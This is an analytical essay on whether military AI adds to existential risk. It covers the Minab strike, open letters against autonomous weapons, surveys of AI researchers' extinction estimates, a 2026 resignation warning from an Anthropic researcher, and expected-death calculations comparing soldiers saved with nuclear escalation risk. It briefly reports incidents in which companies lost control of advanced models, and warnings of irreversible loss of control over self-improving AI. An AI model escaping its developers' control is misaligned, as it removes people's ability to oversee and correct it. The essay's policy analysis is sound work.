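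Human analysts with old pictures of Minab might have made the same mistake, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI caused the disaster. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers had misidentified the building and the databases used to check targets did not show the embassy's correct location. Several people had reviewed that target without modern AI. At Minab, AI may have changed how many targets each reviewer had to deal with and how willing reviewers were to trust what they were shown.

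Maven's early use in Somalia gives no reason to assume that the software makes such mistakes rarer. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians there. Civilian harm rose after the US military introduced the software, though this doesn't show that the software caused the rise. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A program that flags old images could well prevent another strike of this kind, provided it draws on newer information than the program it checks.

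## What academics and AI researchers have said

Opponents of military AI often cite the support of thousands of scientists. Many scientists have signed letters against autonomous weapons, and many have signed a warning that AI could cause human extinction. The existential case depends on a claim that connects the two, that using AI in war makes extinction more likely, and none of the five most-cited statements includes that claim.

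| Statement | Who signed | What they asked for or promised | Extinction in the text? | Military use in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter on autonomous weapons, July 2015 | More than 3,700 AI and robotics researchers, and more than 20,000 others | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | No | Yes |
| Asilomar Principle 18, January 2017 | People at a conference in California, and later thousands of others | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | No | Yes |
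| Letter to the UN, August 2017 | 116 founders of robotics and AI companies | Protection from lethal autonomous weapons | No | Yes |
| Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, July 2018 | About 2,400 people and 160 organisations at its launch | Not to help make or use such weapons | No | Yes |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Hundreds of AI experts and public figures | A global effort to reduce the risk of extinction from AI | Yes | No, except nuclear war as a comparison |

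### Four statements about weapons

The signatories of the 2015 letter, who included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, predicted that if one major power pressed ahead with AI weapons, the rest would follow. The weapons need no rare materials, so they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists, dictators and warlords. The worst harms the letter mentions are assassination and ethnic cleansing. The signatories wrote only that a military AI arms race "would not be beneficial" for humanity as a whole. *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) reprints the letter in full.

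They did not oppose military AI in general. Their objection did not cover cruise missiles or drones whose targets people choose. They thought AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, without adding new tools for killing. They also worried that AI weapons would turn the public against their field.

The 23 Asilomar principles came from a conference in Asilomar, California, and each had the support of at least 90% of attendees. Principle 18 reads in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." The conference also endorsed planning against catastrophic and existential risks from AI, in Principle 21, but the principles do not connect the two concerns.

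The company founders wrote to governments that belonged to the CCW, the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. A meeting on these weapons had just been cancelled because some states had not paid their dues. The founders warned of war on a larger scale than ever and too fast for people to comprehend. This resembles the fear of nuclear escalation, though they did not mention nuclear weapons. Ganascia and colleagues describe them as urging the UN to resume work towards a ban, but the founders never used the word "ban" in their letter. They asked governments to find a way to protect everyone.

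Signatories of the 2018 pledge promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind was one of the organisations that signed. The signatories held that no machine should decide to take a human life, and that such weapons would dangerously destabilise every country. Like the 2015 letter, the pledge leaves room for other military AI, since it opens with a call to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

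### The dispute over the 2015 letter

Within days of the letter's release, the philosopher Jai Galliott called it "misguided" and "reckless". Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who had helped publish the letter, answered in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (2015). Galliott had argued that navies already used such weapons, citing an automatic gun that shoots down missiles. Walsh replied that the gun was defensive and the letter covered only offensive weapons. Galliott also thought the real worry was sentient robots. Walsh answered that the letter did not depend on sentience, because even "stupid AI" in armed quadcopters would be very bad.

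That reply makes the case for a ban easier to defend because it needs no assumptions about superintelligence. It also separates the case from most arguments about extinction. Walsh went further than the letter in one respect, writing that an AI arms race would end in disaster for humanity. He named swarms of quadcopters as the danger, which could kill a great many people but would have difficulty reaching everyone.

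Ganascia and colleagues shared the signatories' unease but thought the letter was poorly reasoned. Their most useful objection is that it uses "autonomous weapons", "AI weapons" and "AI arms" interchangeably. A missile that uses AI to plan its route is not autonomous in the letter's sense, and some autopilots contain no AI. Anyone who cites the letter against military AI in general repeats this confusion.

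Their technical doubts have held up less well. They thought it would be impossible to assemble the data to train a machine to pick out members of a particular group, and they expected such difficulties to delay the weapons the signatories feared, "perhaps indefinitely". Russia's Lancet drone reportedly picks its own targets, though these are mainly vehicles and guns, so the doubt about telling a fighter from a civilian still has some force. They also argued that autonomous weapons would offer little to people who wage dirty wars, who may not care about precision. But such people might still want a weapon that is cheap and needs no willing soldiers.

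Another objection was that the letter contradicted itself, because weapons that only great powers could afford to develop would not soon be cheap enough for warlords. The Kalashnikov is a counterexample, since a great power developed it before it spread around the world. Ukraine's cheap drones also suggest that a weapon can be part of an arms race and widely available at the same time.

Ganascia and colleagues also said, wrongly, that the Pentagon had imposed a ten-year moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2012. The directive they cite required senior officials to review certain weapons before the military developed or used them, but it banned none outright.

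They came closest to the existential argument when they asked whether the signatories might be relying on the precautionary principle, the principle that people should prevent a sufficiently terrible outcome even if it is unlikely. They rejected this argument, quoting Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's remark that few people would give up fifty years of computing because of 1950s fears about a robot takeover. The remark is a good reply to someone who wants to stop all AI research, but a weaker one to someone who wants to ban one kind of weapon, because the world would lose much less from such a ban.

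### Instability without superintelligence

Some academics call for rules on military AI without predicting extinction. One example is *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman, Longpre and colleagues, 2024).

1. Autonomous weapons replace soldiers in many battlefield roles.
2. Fewer of the attacker's own people die, so starting a war costs a government less support at home.
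3. Well-matched rivals fight more small clashes, any of which could grow into a larger war.
4. Strong states face less domestic opposition when they attack weak ones.

The argument made by Simmons-Edler and colleagues would hold even if the weapons never harmed a civilian, and it does not depend on AI having superhuman abilities. They present this as an advantage over warnings about superintelligence, because it requires fewer assumptions about how the technology will develop.

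The argument's main weakness is its second step. Fear of casualties restrains governments, but so do the cost of a war and the risk of losing it, and AI might not change those much. The third step can also be disputed, because the RAND war game suggested that a side that loses only machines has less reason for revenge. If clashes became more frequent but each was less likely to escalate, the overall danger could rise or fall.

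Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that governments will restrict AI research in the name of national security. This is partly a concern for their own profession, like the fear of a backlash in the 2015 letter. That is a reason to judge it separately from their argument about war, which it does not weaken.

The 2025 paper on technically informed regulation, by Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and others, addresses which weapons the rules should cover. Existing frameworks treat a modern drone that has learned to recognise its targets much like an older automatic weapon. The paper proposes a definition based on how a system behaves, so that rules could apply to weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. This would resolve much of the complaint about the 2015 letter's vocabulary. The paper also recommends involving AI researchers at every stage of rulemaking, since people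 who do not know how the models fail may regulate the wrong thing.

### The statement on extinction

The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, published in 2023, calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, suggested a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to a long letter. At that length, the statement does not explain how AI might cause extinction or what anyone should do about it.

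Signing the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk did not commit anyone to opposing military AI. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who signed it, has argued that robots could behave more ethically in war than human soldiers because they would stay calm. Executives from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also signed, and all three companies have supplied the US military. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed weaponisation among AI's urgent risks when the statement was published, but later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which favours military AI.

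The opposite combination also exists. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign against killer robots, yet some of its people criticised the 2023 statement because they wanted scientists to focus on known harms. Adding the signatures on the weapons letters to those on the extinction statement would therefore count many people as supporters of an argument they have never made and may reject.

### What researchers say when someone asks them

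Surveys can reach people who would not sign a letter. The best-known one on military work is *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung, Lauren Kahn and colleagues. In autumn 2019 they surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about 17% of those they invited. They asked whether respondents would support or oppose other researchers working on various military projects. Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

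These answers are dated, since they came before the full-scale war in Ukraine and the large AI companies' defence contracts. They also concern what researchers should work on, not what the weapons might lead to. Still, the gap between 58% and 6% is strong evidence that AI researchers as a group did not object to military AI as such at the time.

The usual source for estimates of extinction risk is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and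 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the extinction question was worded.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take the survey. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the outlook of people who already expected doom (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If others refused for the same reason, the results overstate how worried the field is. About 14% of those invited replied, and about half of them put the risk at 5% or more, which is about 7% of everyone invited. Depending on the views of those who didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. It is very unlikely to be near either end, but the survey alone cannot show where it is.

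People who choose to attend an event about AI risk give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked nearly the same question beforehand, gave a median answer in the 40% to 60% band. Two years of progress in AI and slightly different wording are among the possible causes of the gap, but much of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

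Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is asked. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers in London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" It reports "a very different story" from the usual picture of a field fixated on existential threats. This is consistent with the 5% median, because a researcher could think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still name misinformation, which is already happening, as the bigger worry.

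Forecasts of smaller catastrophes are more relevant to war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which a large nuclear war could cause. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. Some forecasters attributed a large share of the total risk to AI because they thought it would become entangled with the other dangers, which is roughly what calling AI a risk factor means.

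AI experts and skilled forecasters disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance of this happening by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Neither group has a track record of predicting extinctions, and both underestimated how fast AI would improve over the following few years.

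More recent research concerns the pace of AI development. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers who hold this view might support or oppose military use of existing models.

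None of these figures measures how much military use adds to the danger, which is what the existential argument depends on. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might attribute half of that risk to armed forces, or almost none.

### The warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he objected that private companies should not be making this decision alone and that their safety work, though he did not call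 it fake, could not withstand the pressure to compete.

Researchers had left with similar warnings before, but this time a senior employee who was staying publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger's decade ends in 2036, while Coxon's ends around 2030. Coxon also said only that people believed it "could" happen, which is compatible with almost any probability.

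Other researchers soon supported them:

- Samuel Marks of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned (Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.
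- Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).
- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely complete extinction was but saw many ways for AI to cause disaster, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026).

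These warnings were about companies and self-improving AI, not armies. The same is true of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It refers to pressure on countries as well as companies but does not mention military use. Biddle complained later in September that everyone was asking whether rogue AI would end humanity and hardly anyone was asking whether the Department of Defense would.

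Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded at a defence conference on 10 September that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He attributed the reaction to fear of change and of data centres, and said that the free market, industry cooperation and work with the government could reduce the harms (Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*, 2026).

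In his reported remarks, Michael explained why people might be afraid but did not show that they are wrong. His trust in the market also does not address the main complaint, because Marks had blamed commercial pressure for making companies build systems they could not reliably control. Michael was also not a neutral judge, since he leads the Pentagon's drive to adopt AI faster and had been its negotiator in the dispute with Anthropic.

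In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes biological risks and AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously. He considers Coxon sincere but thinks many people at the leading AI companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch. He concedes that they have repeatedly been right about what AI would be able to do, but says this doesn't make them right about what will come next. He expects human bottlenecks to slow AI's self-improvement far more than they expect.

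Philip Ball takes a harder line in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the idea of extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. A company could benefit from a reputation for building something so powerful, but that motive doesn't explain Coxon's views well. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving them up is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, though much weaker evidence that he is right.

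### How much is expert agreement worth?

The existential case depends on several kinds of knowledge, and few people have them all. AI researchers know best whether anyone can control a model or explain its mistakes. People who have studied nuclear forces or served in them are better placed to judge whether a false warning would lead to nuclear war, and diplomats and lawyers know more about whether a ban would hold. A famous computer scientist's view on deterrence therefore deserves attention mainly for the reasons behind it.

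Even within AI, expertise helps with some claims more than others. Hubinger is in an excellent position to say that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, because the claim is about his own job. His figure of 10% is a personal judgement about an event with no precedent, and equally knowledgeable people give very different numbers. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. At least one of them is badly mistaken, so being an eminent AI researcher is not enough to get the answer right.

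Open letters are poor evidence of how common an opinion is, because they collect only the people who agree. Nobody knows how many researchers read the 2015 letter and decided not to sign. About five in six of its signatories were not AI or robotics researchers, and Ganascia and colleagues objected that even the researchers who signed could not speak for the whole field. Companies also select for opinion. Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, so one would expect many of its staff to be worried. If its earliest recruits were the most worried and later moved into senior positions, that alone could produce the pattern Marks described. Field and colleagues found that university researchers were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than those at the leading companies, but it is hard to say whether the company staff know more or have spent more time with people who agree with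 them.

The letter's thousand signatures do not represent a thousand independent judgements, because many of the signatories have read the same books and talked to the same colleagues. One mistake in a shared argument could mislead them all. Walsh told Galliott that anyone who criticises a proposal with such diverse support should explain what they would do instead. This is fair, but the number of supporters does not make the letter's predictions more accurate.

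The signatures are direct evidence of what researchers are willing to do. A person who signs the 2018 pledge is the best authority on whether they will build autonomous weapons, and if enough skilled people refused, armies would find the weapons harder to make. But the history of chemical weapons is a reason for caution. Ganascia and colleagues point out that German and French chemists developed the poison gases of the First World War, and that public horror at their use, not the scientists, brought about the ban.

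The extinction estimates show that the concern extends beyond a fringe, which is a good reason to investigate it. Some people who know more about war share part of this concern. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of US national security leaders by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the highest level at which they would keep pushing for American leadership in AI. They answered before the recent incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models.

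A more useful survey would ask about particular military uses. For example, AI researchers could estimate how often a model that advises on missile warnings would be badly wrong, and nuclear officers could estimate how often the people checking it would miss such an error. Each group would be answering a question it knows something about, and their combined answers would give a much better estimate of the added risk than counting signatures.

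## Benefits of military AI weighed against the added risk

Deciding whether to oppose military AI takes more than a good estimate of the added risk, because giving it up could also lead to deaths. Its defenders say it keeps soldiers out of danger, makes strikes more accurate, stops missiles and drones that are too fast for people to respond to, and deters attacks. Some evidence supports most of these benefits, although much of it concerns remote control rather than AI.

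### Fewer soldiers killed

Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions between January and 20 August 2026, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). In one brigade, about 95% of the robots' tasks are supply runs or evacuations, and only 2% are combat. One soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed, and the seventh brought him back alive. Rescue teams on foot would have had to cross the same ground, whereas losing a robot, Bidochko writes, does not add another casualty.

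Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, calls replacing infantry with ground robots the next "revolution" in warfare. His corps wants to replace about a third of its front-line troops with robots by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. The goal is ambitious because the robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a trench or a building as infantry can.

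Operators steer most of these robots from command centres, watching a video feed, so they are not autonomous weapons. People also remotely controlled the machines in Ukraine's first fully uncrewed assault, in December 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore preserve most of the benefit. AI becomes more important when jamming cuts the link to the operator, or when an army runs short of operators. CSIS calls removing people from direct combat an "existential necessity" for Ukraine, whose army is much smaller than Russia's, so AI will probably account for a growing share of the lives saved.

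It is less clear that the machines reduce total deaths. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) reports that the war in Ukraine killed about 77,700 people on the Russian side and 14,000 on the Ukrainian side in 2025. Russian losses had risen, while Ukrainian losses had stayed fairly stable. Drones now carry out about 95% of battlefield strikes, according to Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). They may well have saved many Ukrainian soldiers, but they have also killed a great many Russian ones.

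### Accuracy, defence and deterrence

CSIS reports that AI navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones might now take one or two. Fewer misses could mean fewer explosions in the wrong place. But the precision was "not very high", and Ukrainian forces expected a drone to land only within a reasonable distance of its target.

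The improved accuracy that spares bystanders also lets an army kill more of the people it targets. Breaking Defense (2025) described a plan to put AI guidance on half of Ukraine's new drones as "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That looks too high. On the CSIS figures, giving AI guidance to half of a fixed number of drones would raise the average success rate from about 15% to 45%, a threefold increase.

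Aguirre accepts part of the humanitarian case. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, he writes that autonomous weapons could distinguish between targets much better than other weapons of mass destruction, and that designers could fairly easily make them spare children and the wounded. He thinks this selectivity would also make governments more willing to use the weapons. Accuracy also doesn't help when someone has chosen the wrong target, as happened at the school in Minab.

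Much of the promised accuracy is still to come. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described the AI in new Russian and Ukrainian drones as limited. More recently, the company SkyFall has been quietly testing software in Ukraine that can pick out individual people, according to The Lowdown Blog (2026).

Opponents of military AI most readily accept its value for defence. AI already helps to identify small attack drones quickly, and a person may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile. Aguirre says that automatic defences against missiles and other uncrewed objects should very probably stay legal. But he has reservations about very effective defences against ballistic missiles, because they could upset nuclear deterrence. If a country expected to stop most of an enemy's retaliation, and the enemy knew this, the country would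 have less reason to hold back from striking first.

Deterrence is the hardest benefit to test, because nobody can count the wars that it prevented. AI might deter an attack by giving one side a technological lead, or by making its defences react too quickly to be caught by surprise. Russia has kept attacking Ukraine despite Ukraine's drones. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a report on its conflict database, counts eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. The rise does not support the claim that military AI is already preventing wars, but it does not show that military AI fails to deter either, since few of these countries have much of it and the wars have many other causes.

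### Soldiers saved against a nuclear war

Aguirre argues that the lives saved by replacing soldiers are far too few to justify even a small rise in the chance of nuclear war. Suppose that a war fought by people would kill N soldiers and has a probability p of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. If autonomous weapons did the fighting, the N soldiers would survive, but the probability of nuclear war would become q. Using the weapons leads to more expected deaths when

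(q − p) × M > N.

He puts M at between 1 billion and 7 billion, and N at tens of thousands at most. N can be larger, since the war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025. But even if machines had done all the fighting that year and nobody had died, the gain would have been cancelled if the chance of a nuclear war killing a billion people had risen by about one in 10,000.

Aguirre cites estimates that the chance of nuclear war between major powers in the next few decades is between 0.5% and 20%. He supposes that autonomous weapons raise this chance by a tenth of its value, or between 0.05 and 2 percentage points. He estimates that this increase would cause between 500,000 and 150 million deaths on average.

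The critic who answered him in the comments is evidently Bogosian, who had already concluded, writing as kbog (2019), in *On AI weapons*, that there was no compelling reason to oppose such weapons. Bogosian started from the 87,000 people a year who were then dying in conflicts involving at least one state. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths for 30 years, it would save

87,000 × 0.25 × 30 ≈ 650,000 lives.

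A rise of 0.065 percentage points in the chance of a nuclear war that kills 1 billion people would cancel this benefit. For a war that kills 7 billion, a rise of 0.009 points would be enough. Each figure is 650,000 divided by the number of people the war would kill.

More people now die in war. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts deaths in conflicts involving states at about 153,000 in 2025. At that rate, the same 25% cut would save about 1.15 million lives over 30 years, and the break-even points would rise to 0.115 and 0.016 percentage points. The table compares both totals with the expected deaths from Aguirre's 10% increase.

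| Chance of nuclear war before the increase | Deaths if it happens | Expected extra deaths | More than 650,000 saved? | More than 1.15 million saved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 billion | 500,000 | No | No |
| 0.5% | 7 billion | 3.5 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 4 billion | 40 million | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 1 billion | 20 million | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 7 billion | 140 million | Yes | Yes |

The benefits of autonomous weapons outweigh the added risk only if nuclear war is both unlikely and, by the standards of these estimates, not very deadly. The newer data slightly widen the range of cases where this holds. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, opposing the weapons is now the better choice only when the baseline chance of such a war is above about 1.15%, compared with 0.65% on the older figures.

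Bogosian accepted that a 10% increase in risk would outweigh the lives saved, but thought that figure too pessimistic. For the middle row of the table, though, the figure would have to be about 60 times too high for his estimate of 650,000 lives saved to outweigh the added risk. He also came to agree that the risk of escalation to nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects on soldiers.

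### How far the numbers can be trusted

The 25% cut in deaths is generous. It would save about 38,000 people a year at the 2025 rate, more than twice the number who died on the Ukrainian side. If Ukraine replaced a third of its soldiers with machines and its deaths fell by a third, it would save about 4,700 people a year, or 3% of the world total. If Russia did the same, the two countries together would save about 20% of the total, provided the machines did not also kill more people. Most of the other deaths are in places such as Gaza and Sudan, where many of the victims are civilians or the armies are much poorer.

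2025 is also unlikely to be typical of the next 30 years. Rustad notes that more people died in battle in the past five years than in the previous twenty. If the wars in Ukraine and Sudan ended, automation could save fewer lives.

The estimates of nuclear risk are also guesses. They differ by a factor of 40, and there has never been a great-power nuclear war to check them against. But opposing military AI comes out ahead in most of the table, so a modest error in the baseline would rarely change the result.

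An error about the direction of the effect would reverse the conclusion. If military AI made nuclear war a tenth less likely, every figure in the table's third column would become a number of lives saved, and opposing military AI would be a terrible mistake. AI that spotted a fault in a warning radar could have that effect. Aguirre's calculation shows that the effect on nuclear war matters more than the effect on soldiers, but not whether military AI makes nuclear war more or less likely.

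The calculation also combines the benefits of some machines with the dangers of others. A robot that carries water to a trench saves lives without threatening anyone's nuclear forces, while software that hunts for submarines could threaten those forces and would save few infantrymen. An army could have the robot without the software. The comparison is most useful for weapons that save lives but could also threaten nuclear forces, such as swarms that attack air defences in place of pilots.

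The table includes only deaths among people alive during the war. A war that killed 7 billion people would leave about a billion survivors, so Aguirre's conclusion does not depend on extinction. Someone who also counts future generations has to add the chance that the survivors die out. Suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would lead to extinction, and that another trillion people would otherwise be born. A rise of 0.05 percentage points in the chance of nuclear war would then mean another 500,000 lives lost on average, doubling the figure in the top row. With 100 trillion future people, it would mean another 50 million. Nobody knows how many people there will be, so this calculation can produce almost any answer. It strengthens the case against a weapon only if there is already good reason to think the weapon makes nuclear war more likely.

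### Would cheaper wars be more frequent?

Bogosian expects less danger mainly because a clash is less likely to escalate if fewer people die at the start. A government can accept compensation for a lost drone more easily than for a dead crew. The RAND war game gives this some support.

Bogosian also doubts that precise weapons make leaders much more willing to fight, because leaders go to war mainly for reasons of national interest. Body armour and field hospitals also reduce soldiers' deaths, and hardly anyone wants to abolish them to discourage governments from starting wars. If automation cut the deaths in each war by a quarter, the number of similar wars would have to grow by more than a third before total deaths rose. That is a large increase, but the calculation leaves out the chance that one of the extra wars becomes nuclear.

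Simmons-Edler and colleagues take the opposing view that governments start more wars when fewer of their own soldiers will die. They argue that this danger grows as the weapons improve, because better machines can replace more soldiers. They also expect weaker enemies that can destroy only robots on the battlefield to look for other ways to make an attacker suffer, possibly through terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians. With fewer people present, journalists would also find it harder to report on the war, and voters might hardly notice it.

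One proposed remedy is to require a substantial human presence on the battlefield. This might well make governments more reluctant to go to war, but it would do so by endangering soldiers whom machines could have replaced. Supporters of the requirement need to be fairly confident that it would prevent more deaths, by averting wars, than it would cause.

Aguirre adds that autonomous attacks may be hard to trace and carry little risk for the attacker, and cites American drone strikes as a sign of how much that matters. Bogosian replies that a country which does not know who attacked it cannot retaliate at once. He also asks how these weapons can make dangerous escalation more likely and still seem safe to the people who use them.

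Both can be true, because leaders can be wrong about what is safe. In the RAND game, attacking uncrewed craft was an easy way to start, but it led to the sinking of a crewed submarine.

The overall effect depends on how often clashes begin and how often they lead to nuclear war. Suppose autonomous weapons make clashes 50% more frequent and each clash 20% less likely to lead to nuclear war. The chance of nuclear war then rises by about 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). If each clash is instead 40% less likely to lead to nuclear war, the overall chance falls by 10%. No existing evidence can distinguish between these cases. The rise in conflicts between states since 2023 fits the first case, but the researchers who recorded it connect it with America's retreat from the international order it built, and many of the clashes involved ordinary aircraft, missiles and artillery. The war in Ukraine fits the second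 case a little better, since years of heavy drone use have not led to nuclear war, but a single war is very weak evidence.

### Should tiny probabilities decide policy?

On current data, the break-even rise in the chance of nuclear war is between about one in 900 and one in 6,000. Nobody could measure a change that small. Even historians who could replay the next 30 years a hundred times would probably not notice it.

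One answer is that a government should not deny its army a weapon that would save soldiers because of a number nobody can check. Bogosian points out that people have a poor record of predicting the effects of new military technology. It is also easy to invent a story in which almost any policy leads to nuclear war. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons might make a country look weak and tempt a rival to attack. If the chance of this is one in 1,000, the same arithmetic would also rule out the ban, so the method gives a government very little guidance.

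Aguirre draws the opposite lesson from the poor record of prediction. He thinks precaution is wise if nobody knows what a new weapon will do. A government that goes ahead is also guessing, since it acts as though the added risk were below the break-even point. Societies do act on small risks elsewhere. American regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year, and few people think this excessive. But engineers can estimate that risk from the failure records of pumps and valves, and no such records exist for wars between autonomous weapons.

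Aguirre's argument also starts from a danger that is not tiny. Even the lowest estimate he cites for the chance of great-power nuclear war within a few decades is one in 200, and the weapons for it already exist. Military AI would change that chance only slightly, but his argument is still stronger than one based on drones hunting down every person on Earth, because that whole chain of events is improbable.

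A small estimated increase in existential risk deserves the most weight when there is good independent reason to believe that the technology raises the risk, and when giving it up would sacrifice little. Software for tracking an enemy's nuclear submarines meets both conditions fairly well, because it threatens the enemy's ability to retaliate and an army without it would lose few additional soldiers. Ground robots that carry supplies meet neither, because nobody has described a plausible way for them to start a nuclear war and they save lives every week. Autonomous attack drones are harder to judge, because they may replace soldiers in some of the most dangerous work and researchers still disagree about whether they make a major war more or less likely. Better evidence about how clashes escalate would help more here than a more precise calculation.

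## What opponents ask for, and how far they have got

Opponents of military AI ask for at least five things. Some want engineers and companies to refuse the work. Others want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, a rule that humans must control every use of force, or a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. WILPF and a few others want armed forces to give up AI altogether.

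| Demand | Danger it would reduce | Danger it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to work on military AI | Any of them, if enough skilled people refuse | Most of it, if armies can hire someone else |
| Ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons | Mass killing, genocide and armed repression | Attacks on radars, submarines and command posts |
| Require human control over attacks | Clashes too fast for anyone to stop | Bad advice to the person in control |
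| Keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions | A machine launching by itself | False warnings, and conventional attacks on nuclear forces |
| End all military use | Every route that runs through an army | A company losing control of its own model |

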